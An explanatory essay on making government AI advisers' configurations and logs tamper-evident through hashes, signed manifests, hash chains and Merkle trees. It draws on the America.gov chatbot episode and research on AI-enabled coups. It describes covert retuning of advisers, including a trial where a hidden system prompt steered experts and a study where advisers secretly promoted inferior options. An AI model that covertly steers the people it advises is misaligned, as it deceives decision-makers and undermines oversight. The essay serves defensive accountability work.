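# Tamper-evident records of government AI advisers

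## Why an AI adviser's owner can change its advice unseen

An AI adviser is an AI system that a government's leadership consults for analysis or recommendations. Human advisers can also mislead a cabinet, but an AI adviser's owner can change its recommendations by editing a few files, and the people who read the advice may not notice. Tamper-evident records are one proposed remedy. Someone takes a digital fingerprint of the system at regular intervals and whenever it changes, and stores the fingerprints so that nobody can later rewrite them without leaving a visible mismatch. The techniques come from computer security. Whether they would help when a ruler owns the adviser, employs its operators and appoints its inspectors depends as much on politics as on technology.

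### America.gov, September 2026

A recent American case illustrates the difficulty. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that answers questions about the federal government. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's National Design Studio built the site and the General Services Administration, a federal agency, runs it. Two commercial models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, produce the answers from about 29,000 government websites.

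Some of those answers contradicted the president. When the news agency AFP asked on launch day whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 election, the chatbot replied that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. Asked the same question on 30 September, it refused to discuss past elections, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The Associated Press's *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert et al., 2026) describes earlier refusals, the first during the launch event while Trump was still speaking. The chatbot also refused to answer questions about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions.

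The White House neither confirmed nor denied that anyone had intervened, and said that America.gov "will continue to be updated" with accurate federal information. AFP found it unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. The CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale wrote that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot, while Raw Story stated the change as fact in its headline, *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). Fortune ran the Associated Press story under a headline saying that the White House made the chatbot stop answering, but the reporters wrote only that the site began modifying its answers.

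The chatbot's answers varied on 30 September, so the reports don't show a clear before and after. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot refused to answer that question when Lotz, an Axios reporter, asked it at about 9:15 that morning. An editor in New Jersey also got a refusal, but a colleague in Arkansas got the electoral vote, 306 to 232 for Joe Biden. By the time the article came out that afternoon, Lotz was getting the launch-day answers again. Answers about inflation also varied. Dale reported a refusal on 30 September, while AFP got an answer based on official price statistics the same day, though it seems to have worded the question differently.

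David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, gave Lotz several explanations that involve no interference. By chance, a model may treat a borderline question as too political one time and not the next. Gemini and Grok may also handle such a question differently. The site also reuses stored answers, for up to two hours by its own account. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance might explain the pattern but said the site's guardrails could also be shaping answers to suit the president or the president's party.

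The phrase "political commentary" recurs in the refusals that AFP and Axios received, which suggests a standing instruction of some kind but does not show when it was added. Someone may have added it during the launch, or it may have been there from the start and taken effect only some of the time. The store of old answers would also have made any change harder to date, because some users would have kept receiving the earlier reply for a while.

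So outsiders could establish that the answers had varied, but not what caused this (new instructions, a filter, a switch from one model to the other), when the change happened or who ordered it. The General Services Administration did not immediately answer Lotz's request for information about the guardrails, and the chatbot, when asked, replied that it could not share or reconstruct its internal instructions. A fuller reply from the chatbot would have been weak evidence, since its instructions can dictate what it says about them. If someone independent had held dated fingerprints of the instructions from the evening of 28 September and from the 30th, comparing them would have taken seconds. Different fingerprints would have proved that the instructions had been edited, while identical ones would have ruled out the instructions and left chance, stored answers and the other parts of the system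 as possible causes.

### An adviser in the cabinet room

America.gov is a public chatbot in a democracy, and no leader relies on it for advice. People noticed the change in its answers only because the chatbot was public. Reporters in several states could ask it the same question within hours of each other, and a senator could post a screenshot of the answer. The public doesn't see the answers that an AI adviser gives to a cabinet.

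On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven hereditary monarchies, approved the launch of a Cabinet AI Adviser. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) describes 32 specialised AI assistants that analyse policies, legislation and strategies, assess their likely effects, review practice abroad and make recommendations. They are also meant to work with ministers around the clock, following up decisions and their implementation. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, chaired the meeting and said the aim was "faster and more accurate decisions".

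Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد يوجه 3 رسائل رئيسية لفرق العمل* (2026) gives a longer account of the announcement, in Arabic. The assistants estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of items that come before the Cabinet. They take national priorities into account and base their recommendations on approved inputs and sources. The system also serves the Ministerial Council for AI and Development. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president and head of the Presidential Court, chaired that council's meeting a week later, according to Al Bayan's *المجلس الوزاري للذكاء الاصطناعي والتنمية يستعرض المرحلة الثانية من مشروع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). At the 2 September meeting, the Cabinet also adopted a procedure for using the adviser to help issue its own decisions, so that government business continues without interruption.

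Al Bayan reports commitments to protect the privacy of matters before the Cabinet and to meet the country's cybersecurity standards. These commitments guard against outsiders but do not restrain insiders. The account does not identify who writes the assistants' instructions or who decides which sources are "approved". It also mentions no log of changes to the system and no outside body with a right to inspect it. A log may still exist, since a competent operator would normally keep one for its own purposes, but if only the operator holds the log, the operator can edit it.

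Later coverage has focused on speed. On 11 September, in Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026), Emirati specialists praised the adviser for making government decisions faster and more efficient. On 25 November, The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) described a new platform that the Cabinet had approved as part of a plan to spread AI across government services.

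Suppose a cabinet is weighing a new port, and someone adds one line to the instructions of the AI assistant that estimates economic effects, telling it to treat the sponsor's traffic forecast as settled. The next morning's assessment recommends the port and includes the usual tables and sources, so ministers see little sign of the change. They have no earlier assessment of the same port to compare it with, and nobody elsewhere is asking the same question. A minister who suspects something must raise it with the people who run the system.

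Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on covert changes to AI systems, regard a broad political slant as the least worrying kind of subversion, because evaluators can detect it by repeatedly asking the model politically sensitive questions. This reassurance holds for public chatbots but is weaker for a cabinet's adviser, because the people allowed to question it are mostly ministers and officials who owe their posts to the leader.

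### What can change, and what a fingerprint catches

The core of an AI adviser is its weights, the numbers set by training that make up the model. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more, and nobody can spot a political leaning by looking at them. Changing them to get a desired result takes some skill. The tamperer has to train the model further, or train a different version elsewhere and replace the original with it, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap attack.

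The system prompt is much easier to change. It is a set of standing instructions, written in ordinary language, that the operator gives the model and the person asking usually doesn't see. Anyone with access to the file can rewrite it in a minute, as with the line about the port. The answers also depend on the reference documents the model may consult, the tools it can use, the filters that block or alter its output, and various settings. All of these, together with the system prompt and the weights, make up the adviser's configuration. Retuning means changing the configuration so that the advice suits someone's wishes. Operators also often change it to correct errors or add new documents, and the White House's word "updated" could describe either kind of change. A tamperer may also leave the configuration alone and alter the stored answers, if last year's advice has become embarrassing.

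A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice any change to the file gives a different one. Someone trying to find another file that matches an existing hash would have to try about 2<sup>256</sup> files before expecting a match, which is far beyond any computer. The hash also reveals almost nothing about a large file, so an operator can share the hash of a secret prompt without revealing the prompt. If the text is very short, though, an outsider can guess candidates and hash each one. A checker who sees two different hashes learns only that the files differ, and can't tell whether someone corrected a comma or added an order to suppress bad news.

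A digital signature is used to establish who vouched for a file, which a hash alone cannot do. The signer keeps a private key, a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. If a single character of the file changes afterwards, the check fails. But a signature identifies the key rather than the person using it, so anyone who steals the key can sign with it. A signature also does not prove when it was made. An agency that holds its own key can sign a statement today and date it last March, or sign two contradictory statements about the same day. Other people can catch this only if they have kept copies of what the agency signed earlier, usually in an append-only log, a list in which removing or editing an entry is detectable.

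Writers on the subject, including Banerjee and Aarne, often ask for "tamper-proof" logs. Strictly, a tamper-proof record is one that nobody can alter, while a tamper-evident record is one that nobody can alter without detection, like the seal on a medicine bottle. Banerjee and Aarne mention one device for protecting training data, a drive that accepts each entry once and never lets anyone overwrite it. Such a drive is a serious obstacle to a dishonest clerk, but a ruler can have it replaced. A record can at most reveal tampering by the person who owns the premises, and only if some of the evidence is kept elsewhere.

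### Five possible tamperers

The people who might retune an adviser or doctor its records have different kinds of access and different reasons.

| Tamperer | What they can reach | What they may want |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | Everything, by giving an order; seldom the files in person | Advice that supports a decision already taken, and a file showing that the experts agreed |
| Aides | The questions and documents that go in, the summaries that come out, sometimes the system prompt | Favour with the leader, gentler bad news, a rival's project sunk |
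| The operating agency | System prompt, documents, filters, settings, logs and stored answers | To please superiors or hide its own mistakes |
| The supplier | The weights and every update; prompts and filters too, if it hosts the system | Commercial or political advantage, or its home government's goodwill |
| An intruder | Whatever the break-in opens | Advice that serves a foreign state, or a scandal that discredits the adviser |

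Most security assumes that the tamperer lacks permission, but a leader can authorise changes to their own adviser. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", so a change that the leader orders violates it only if the change is secret. Rules that require two officials to approve a change are of little use if both will approve whatever the leader asks. Banerjee and Aarne's closest case is the company executive, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and put pressure on the internal review. They cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents for that sort of unaccountable power. A leader may face fewer checks than those companies did, because they operated under courts and regulators that they did not appoint.

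In the other four rows, the leader may be the victim. An aide who trims the documents going into the system deceives the leader as well as everyone else, and so does an agency that softens its forecasts. A leader who distrusts the people around them therefore has a selfish reason to want a record those people cannot doctor, even with no wish to be accountable. This is probably the most realistic way such a record would come about in an autocracy, though the leader would be tempted to exempt themselves from it.

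A supplier may shape a model's advice without meaning to. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its developer, xAI, acknowledged the behaviour and called it an unintended effect of information the model had about its own origins, according to *a research agenda for secret loyalties*. Grok is one of the two models behind America.gov. Such a tendency can arise without anyone editing a government file, and comparing fingerprints will not reveal a preference that training instilled before the first fingerprint was taken.

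As for intruders, Banerjee and Aarne judge foreign states the most likely attackers of advanced AI systems, with insiders somewhat less likely. They fear, among other harms, that policymakers will receive briefings that consistently favour an adversary's interests. They expect such attackers mainly to plant material in the training data, again before the adviser goes into service. They also list AI agents that pursue their own goals. Such an agent would have to act through somebody's account, usually the agency's or the supplier's, so for record-keeping it belongs in one of those two rows.

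### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of fingerprinting AI systems to guard against covert changes by their owners draws heavily on research into coups. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, argues that a head of state, military official or company executive could use AI systems to seize power, even in an established democracy. Rulers have always needed soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. AI systems that replaced them might be openly or secretly loyal to one person.

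Among many countermeasures, the report recommends that developers hash a model's weights immediately after training, save the hash in several safe places and regularly check that the weights still match it. It also recommends logging how people use the systems and reviewing the logs for suspicious patterns. It says the security should hold against the most senior insiders, which makes it relevant to a leader. The report also says people should always have access to the model spec, the document that describes how a developer means its model to behave, for any model they deal with. They could then check that nobody has designed the model to serve someone else's interests. These people would include a minister who reads an AI adviser's recommendations.

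Banerjee and Aarne recommend that operators periodically verify that the model answering questions matches a reference hash, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They also say that developers should sign each successive version of a model and that several people should have to authorise a new deployment. The logs should state who approved the deployment, what tests were run and how the model was meant to behave. Banerjee and Aarne address swapped system prompts in a footnote.

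Forethought has since applied the argument to ordinary government. Its *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes logging the US government's use of AI comprehensively, classing the logs as federal records, and automatically alerting bodies such as congressional committees when an AI system behaves suspiciously. It also notes that government contracts often require the supplier to retain no data. In those cases the company that runs the model has no copy of the questions and answers, so if the government loses or edits its own copy, there may be no other record of the original.

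None of these works proposes tamper-evident records for a leader's own adviser, and applying the idea to one changes it in two ways. The first change is political. Forethought says its countermeasures are meant for democracies, though it thinks many of the principles apply more widely, and it concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the countermeasures. It counts on legislatures, rival officials and companies to resist. A cabinet that a ruler can dismiss at will resists less, or not at all.

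The other is scope. Forethought worries mainly about loyalties hidden in the weights, so it asks developers to fingerprint the weights. The line about the port would not change them. Neither would a new instruction to avoid "political commentary", if that is what happened at America.gov. A checker who compared only the models' fingerprints would have reported no change.

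## Deciding what to record

A fingerprint reveals changes only in the files it covers, so someone has to decide which parts of an AI adviser to include. The research on coups began with the weights. An experiment published in October 2026 suggests that the instructions deserve the same care, because the researchers swayed experienced analysts without changing the weights.

### A hidden instruction and fifty analysts

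Anthropic notes in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) that people who hand work to an AI agent usually assume they still make the important decisions themselves. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of a policy or treatment. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8 (Cornelißen, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026). They had to estimate how an advisory programme had affected the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to extend or end the programme.

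Participants faced four choices that had no single right answer, which Turner (2026) reproduces in *AI advice and expert judgment*. They could measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. They could adjust for differences between farms directly or use difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed over time. They could include every member of the cooperative or only the enrolled farms, and they could give big producers more weight or count each farm equally.

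For each of these choices, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the participant's agent would favour. The researchers wrote the result into a system prompt that participants couldn't see. They also instructed the agent to argue honestly, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. According to Cornelißen, no participant suspected that anyone had set the agent's position.

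Participants chose the side the agent favoured in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The paper also gives the effect as 72 percentage points, which is the difference between 86% of people choosing an option when the agent favours it and 14% choosing it when the agent favours the alternative. Participants who had already taken a side switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed with them.

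The direct effect on the final recommendation was weaker and uncertain. The agent's lean moved the recommendation by 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, so a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the lean had no effect. The trial therefore did not establish a direct effect by the usual 5% standard. But the recommendation depends on the analysis, and the leans on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers call this finding exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the 86%. If it is confirmed, someone could steer the adviser toward a particular recommendation by influencing its choice of method, without asking for that recommendation.

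Afterwards the researchers asked participants to justify their choices. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, though 77% repeated its arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Slightly more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Investigators who relied on interviews would therefore have heard respectable reasons for each choice but little about where those reasons came from.

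All 50 participants used the same model with identical weights, but five coin flips could produce 32 different sets of leans. Hashes of the system prompts would have distinguished these sets.

The trial had only one task, with artificial data, and the participants knew the methods but were new to the subject. Nearly a third had two years' experience of analysis or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had started. Both options were defensible at every step, so the trial does not show that people would follow an agent towards a bad choice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues that does provide evidence of this. Some of the AI advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. Among 233 participants,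 this raised the odds of preferring such an option roughly five to eight times, and most people still called the advisers helpful. The decisions were personal, such as which fitness tracker to buy.

Applying any of this to rulers takes some guesswork. A minister usually reads a finished assessment and may never see the choices of method behind it, which probably makes those choices harder to contest. Few ministers could check them anyway. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports that among 20 professionals using one AI agent, the people who handed over more of the work got further with the task but ended up with invalid solutions more often, while experts more often scrutinised the agent's output. On the other hand, politicians tend to have firm views and rival advisers, whereas the analysts in the trial had no stake in its fictional cooperative. The trial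 also has little relevance to a leader who orders the lean, and more to ministers and officials who don't know about it.

Even without an assigned lean, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so removing the instruction would not have made it neutral. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI analysts a fixed dataset and hypothesis, varied the model and the framing of the prompt, and got a spread of analyses similar to that among independent human teams. An adviser's habits can therefore change when the operator switches models, even if the operator doesn't intend to mislead anyone, so the record needs to include the switch.

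### The parts of a configuration

Someone who wants the AI adviser to favour a new port when the cabinet consults it could alter the model's weights, although this is the most laborious way to influence its advice. The weights are usually stored in a set of large files, and an operator who holds the files can hash each one. When a supplier runs the model on its own computers, the government may have only a version name, and the supplier may be able to change which model that name refers to. The government then needs a signed statement of the hashes from the supplier.

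A tamperer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's behaviour. Training an adapter on reports that praise ports takes far less computation than retraining the whole model. The hashes of the original files stay the same, so the record must list every adapter the system loads and the strength at which it applies each.

Numerical precision is easier to overlook. Operators often round the weights to save memory, for example from 16 bits per number to 8 or 4. Rounding changes some answers slightly, and a skilled tamperer might prepare a model that seems neutral at full precision but gives biased answers once rounded. If the operator saves the rounded weights as new files, their hashes will differ from those of the original files. But some software rounds the weights only as it loads them, which leaves the hashes unchanged,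 so the precision setting needs to be recorded too.

The system prompt is short and quick to hash. But software often assembles it again for each question, adding the date or the user's name or role. Someone who hashed only the template would miss a sentence that the software inserts when the finance minister logs in. The operator should hash the template and the code that fills it in, and save the assembled text with each answer.

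The advice can change even if nobody alters a word in the reference documents. Removing one sceptical traffic forecast from the library might be enough, and so might changing the search software so that the sponsor's study always comes first. The operator can hash each document, the search index and the search software. If the adviser searches the live web, the operator can't hash the sources in advance and has to save a copy of whatever the adviser found. These records would not reveal that a forecast was already false when it entered the library.

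Tools are programs that the model can call on, such as databases and calculators. Suppose the port would cost $1.5 billion and earn $100 million a year for 30 years, and the adviser uses a calculator to convert future income into today's money. At a discount rate of 3%, the income is worth about $1.96 billion today and the port looks like a good investment. At 7%, it is worth about $1.24 billion and the port loses money. Changing the discount rate can therefore reverse the recommendation even if the model, the prompt and the documents stay the same. The operator can hash the code and settings of its own tools. For outside services, it can only save each request and reply.

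Output filters work on the answer after the model has written it. A filter that deletes sentences about cost overruns would benefit the sponsor. A filter may be a simple list of words or another AI model with its own weights and prompt, all of which need hashing.

Sampling settings control how the model picks its words, which it usually does partly at random. A high "temperature" makes unlikely words more frequent and borderline recommendations less stable. A tight length limit could cut off caveats that come last. These settings are a few numbers in a text file, so hashing them takes very little computation.

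Some advisers also keep notes from earlier conversations. If an aide repeatedly mentions that the minister dislikes gloomy forecasts, the adviser may save a note saying so, even though the aide never edited a file. These notes change with use, so a weekly hash would miss most of their history. The operator should save the notes that the adviser consulted for each answer.

Finally, a system with several models needs a rule for choosing among them, as America.gov presumably does with Gemini and Grok. Someone who notices that one model gives answers more favorable to ports can route port questions to it. The rule may also depend on who is asking. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that releases a new chatbot to some customers first, which is common practice in software. The same mechanism could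 give one minister a different adviser from the rest of the cabinet. The operator should hash the rule and log which model answered each question.

### One hash over the whole list

A manifest is a list of all these parts with the hash of each. The operator hashes the manifest itself to get a single top hash, which stands for the entire configuration. With *n* parts, the calculation is

top hash = SHA-256(name₁, hash₁, name₂, hash₂, …, nameₙ, hashₙ).

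Without the names, someone could swap the roles of two files and keep the same set of hashes. Everyone also has to use the same order and format, or two people could compute different top hashes for the same system.

The sizes below are invented but realistic for a large adviser, and the times assume a computer reads and hashes 2 gigabytes per second.

| Part | Size | Time to hash |
|---|---|---|
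| Weights: one trillion parameters at one byte each | 1,000 GB | 500 seconds |
| Reference documents and search index | 50 GB | 25 seconds |
| Filters and tools | 2 GB | 1 second |
| Adapter | 1 GB | half a second |
| System prompt | 20 kB | 10 millionths of a second |
| Precision, sampling and routing settings | 10 kB | 5 millionths of a second |

The whole job takes just under nine minutes, nearly all of it spent on the weights. It can go faster if the weights are in many files and several processors work on them at once, provided the storage can keep up. The adviser can keep running during the job, and it would be easy to do this once a night.

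Changing one word of the system prompt gives it an unrelated hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop at the end of the sentence it begins ef537f25. The prompt's new hash alters one line of the manifest and so produces an entirely different top hash. The operator can compute the new top hash in a fraction of a second by reusing the old hashes for the other parts. A suspicious checker should not rely on those old hashes, because the files may have changed since they were hashed.

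If a top hash covers everything and clerks add documents to the library every day, the hash will change every day and people will soon ignore the changes. It's probably better to keep two manifests, one for parts that should rarely change (weights, prompt, filters, routing) and another for parts that change constantly. For a large library, arranging the document hashes in a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes, lets a checker confirm one document without fetching the rest.

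The operator then signs the manifest. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a specification for signing AI models in much this way. Software hashes each of the model's files, lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model stays unchanged. Signers can use an ordinary private key, a certificate from an organisation, or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity and records it in a public log.

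The specification is mainly for people who download a model and want to know that it is what the developer released. That covers the supplier's part of the adviser but not the prompt, filters and settings that the operator adds later. Since the format accepts any set of files, an operator could include these too and sign the whole set. The supplier would sign for the weights and the agency for everything else, so that each is answerable for the parts it controls.

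A valid signature does not prove that the manifest is complete. If an agency leaves a filter off the manifest, it can edit that filter without changing the top hash. The record's designers should therefore agree on the required parts beforehand, and someone with access to the system should check that it loads nothing else.

### What to keep for each answer

The manifest identifies the system but not what it advised, so each answer also needs a log entry. The entry should hold the question as the adviser received it, the assembled prompt, the documents and notes the adviser consulted, the results from its tools, the answer, the time, and the top hash of the configuration in force. If the system filters answers, the entry should hold the answer before and after filtering. If a cabinet received no warning about cost overruns, it could then check whether the model failed to mention them or a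 filter removed them.

Every answer needs a log entry, including answers that nobody used. Suppose the adviser recommends the port 30% of the time because the case is weak and its answers vary by chance. An aide who asks five times has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one favourable answer, and can pass on only that one. The manifest would not reveal this because the configuration never changes. Five entries for the same question in ten minutes would reveal it, provided that the log numbers its entries and the aide cannot use the system without creating one.

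Each change to the configuration needs its own entry, with the top hash before and after, the reason, who made the change and who authorised it. Who authorised it is the hardest to record truthfully. A leader can give an order by telephone, and the official who carries it out may enter their own name, or the name of someone who has just left. Requiring the authoriser to sign with their own key would at least make it harder to blame a colleague.

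Ojewale and colleagues propose a similar record for banks, hospitals and other organisations that use language models. Each entry records the time, the type of event, the system and person involved, and the model, dataset and deployment concerned. It also has an identifier, details of the event, and hashes linking it to the previous entry. The log covers technical events, such as a change to the settings of a live system, and human decisions, such as approving a deployment, waiving a rule under stated conditions, or attesting that a licence is in order. An organisation could require an approval to appear in the log before any deployment goes ahead. In their example of a bank chatbot, a customer complains about unsuitable mortgage advice some months after the launch. Investigators use the log to find out which model version and prompt were active when the chatbot gave the advice, and who had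 approved them.

They also wrote a small program to show that the approach is practical. One of its example entries shows how a log can look thorough and still omit what matters. The entry registers a dataset with the version "latest" and no hash of the contents, so a year later nobody could tell which data it referred to.

Their framework also records mostly metadata rather than raw text. The program logs hashes of questions and answers, plus at most a short preview. This protects the privacy of a bank's customers, and if someone later produces a transcript, an investigator can check it against the hash. But if the operator destroys the transcript, nobody can recover it from the hash. For a cabinet's adviser, the advice itself is the most important thing to preserve, so somebody has to keep the full text, encrypted if it is secret.

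Storage is not a serious obstacle. If each of 32 assistants gave 1,000 answers a day and each entry took up 100 kilobytes, the log would grow by 3.2 gigabytes a day, or about 1.2 terabytes a year. That is slightly more than the storage needed for one copy of the trillion-parameter model.

### What existing rules require

The framework of Ojewale and colleagues and the OpenSSF specification are voluntary, as is international guidance. A companion report to the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing AI agents. Two texts have legal force: Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, and a clause that the US General Services Administration puts in its contracts for AI.

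| Text | Status | Logs | Tamper evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail | Proposal | Yes: changes, approvals and use | Yes |
| OpenSSF model signing | Voluntary specification | No | Yes, for the signed files |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Law, for high-risk systems | Yes | No |
| US contract clause 552.239-7001 | Contract term | None reported | None reported |

Ojewale and colleagues explain that Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, so that regulators can verify that the systems operated as intended. Other articles require the companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 12 does not require the logs to be tamper-evident, so an operator could comply with an ordinary file that its own staff can edit.

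The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. The date may hardly matter for a cabinet's adviser, because the list includes policing, border control, hiring and the courts, but a system that analyses policy for ministers does not clearly belong in any of its categories. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An assistant that assesses both ports and missile purchases would not qualify, but a government could avoid the logging duty for security matters by running a separate copy for them.

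The American clause, numbered 552.239-7001, went through two rounds of public comment. It became final in autumn 2026 and took effect on 19 October, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The agency issued it as a deviation from its existing rules, which allows contracting officers to use it before formal rulemaking. It covers purchases of chatbots, agents and similar products that handle government data. A contractor that materially violates the clause must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours.

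Another duty in the policy comes closer to covering retuning. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that a contractor has seven days to tell the government about any material change that makes the model's output significantly more biased or less truthful, weakens its guardrails or degrades its performance. The government may run its own automated tests for bias and truthfulness and suspend the model at any time. Will mentions no duty to keep a log of changes, tamper-evident or otherwise.

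The seven-day rule requires a contractor to report a change only if the contractor judges that it made the model worse. A contractor that considers its new version less biased has nothing to report, even if the advice shifts noticeably. The rule also protects the government rather than the public, since if officials request a change themselves, the contractor's notice goes to the same government that requested it.

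## Building a log that cannot be quietly rewritten

Under Article 12, the agency that operates an AI adviser could keep a log that its own staff can edit. Computer scientists have known since 1991 how to make such edits detectable. The operator links the entries so that changing any of them also changes one short hash that represents the whole log, and people outside the operator's control keep copies of that hash. Linking the entries takes almost no effort, but getting copies of the hash to independent parties takes more, and two of the four recent AI logging systems described below omit this step.

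### A chain of hashes

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

hashᵢ = SHA-256(i, contentᵢ, hashᵢ₋₁).

A log of the port episode might look like this. The hashes are invented and cut to two characters.

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The adviser goes into service | none | 3f |
| 2 | An official adds a line treating the sponsor's traffic forecast as settled | 3f | 91 |
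| 3 | The adviser recommends the port | 91 | c4 |
| 4 | The official removes the line | c4 | 7b |

Suppose the official later edits entry 2 to read "corrects a spelling mistake". Its hash changes from 91 to, say, e8, but entry 3 still contains 91, so anyone who recomputes the hashes finds a mismatch. The official can put e8 into entry 3, but this changes entry 3's hash, which then no longer matches the one in entry 4. Once the official has updated entry 4 too, the chain is internally consistent, and the only trace of the edit is that the last hash is no longer 7b. A minister who wrote down 7b before the edit can prove that someone rewrote the log, but if nobody recorded that hash, an inspector cannot tell the false chain from the true one.

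Recomputing a long chain is quick. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small software library that keeps such a chain for AI-assisted work and adds an entry in about 22 microseconds. At roughly that speed, an operator could rebuild a chain of a million entries in less than a minute. Nakrani acknowledges that the library cannot by itself defend against someone who controls the storage and recomputes the whole chain.

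The idea of linking records in this way comes from Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*. They wanted inventors to be able to prove when they had written down an idea, and modelled their scheme on the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to slip in a new one. A customer sends the hash of a document to a time-stamping service. The service returns a signed certificate that also contains details of the previous customer's request, and later tells the customer who came next. Anyone who doubts the date can ask the next customer for their certificate, which should contain the disputed document's hash. Because other customers already hold the neighbouring certificates, the service could only backdate a document by inventing a chain of false customers long enough to outlast anyone checking it.

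The company Surety has used the method since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), which includes 2018 photographs of Haber holding a New York Times that printed the current hash. To rewrite the chain undetected, Surety would also have to replace every archived copy of the newspaper.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, wanted to stop an attacker who captures a computer from reading the log entries it made before the capture or altering them undetected. In an email quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey explains that the computer authenticates each record with a secret key and then derives the next key with a one-way function, a calculation that nobody can feasibly reverse. If the computer deletes each key after use, an intruder who breaks in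 on Thursday finds Thursday's key but cannot work out Wednesday's. This would help against a foreign intruder in the adviser's systems but would do little against the operating agency, which could keep a copy of the starting key. Kelsey adds that the method only works if the machine can be trusted when it writes the log.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the log's operator may be dishonest from the start. Auditors repeatedly ask the operator to prove that old entries are still there and that the current log extends earlier versions. The scheme needs at least one auditor whom nobody can corrupt, and Crosby and Wallach point out that tampering can't be detected if nobody examines the log. Their assumptions fit a government's AI adviser best, since the agency that writes the log is also one of the parties more likely to tamper with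 it.

### Merkle trees and their proofs

Auditors will only check often if checking takes few resources, and checking a hash chain takes a lot of data. Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving one event belongs to a chain of 80 million might take 800 megabytes. Their prototype needed 3 kilobytes because it arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree.

In a log with eight entries, the operator hashes each entry to get hashes 1 to 8. Hashing these in pairs gives four more: hash 1–2, hash 3–4, hash 5–6 and hash 7–8. Pairing again gives hash 1–4 and hash 5–8, and hashing those two together gives a single root. The operator signs the root along with the number of entries, and this signed statement is the log head. Changing a comma in entry 3 changes hash 3, then hash 3–4, hash 1–4 and the root.

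An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose a minister holds the log head and wants to confirm that entry 3, the port recommendation, is there. The operator supplies hash 4, hash 1–2 and hash 5–8. The minister's software hashes the recommendation, combines the result with hash 4 to get hash 3–4, combines that with hash 1–2 to get hash 1–4, and combines that with hash 5–8. If the result equals the root in the log head, the entry is in the log exactly as the minister has it. The minister learns nothing about the other seven entries except the three hashes.

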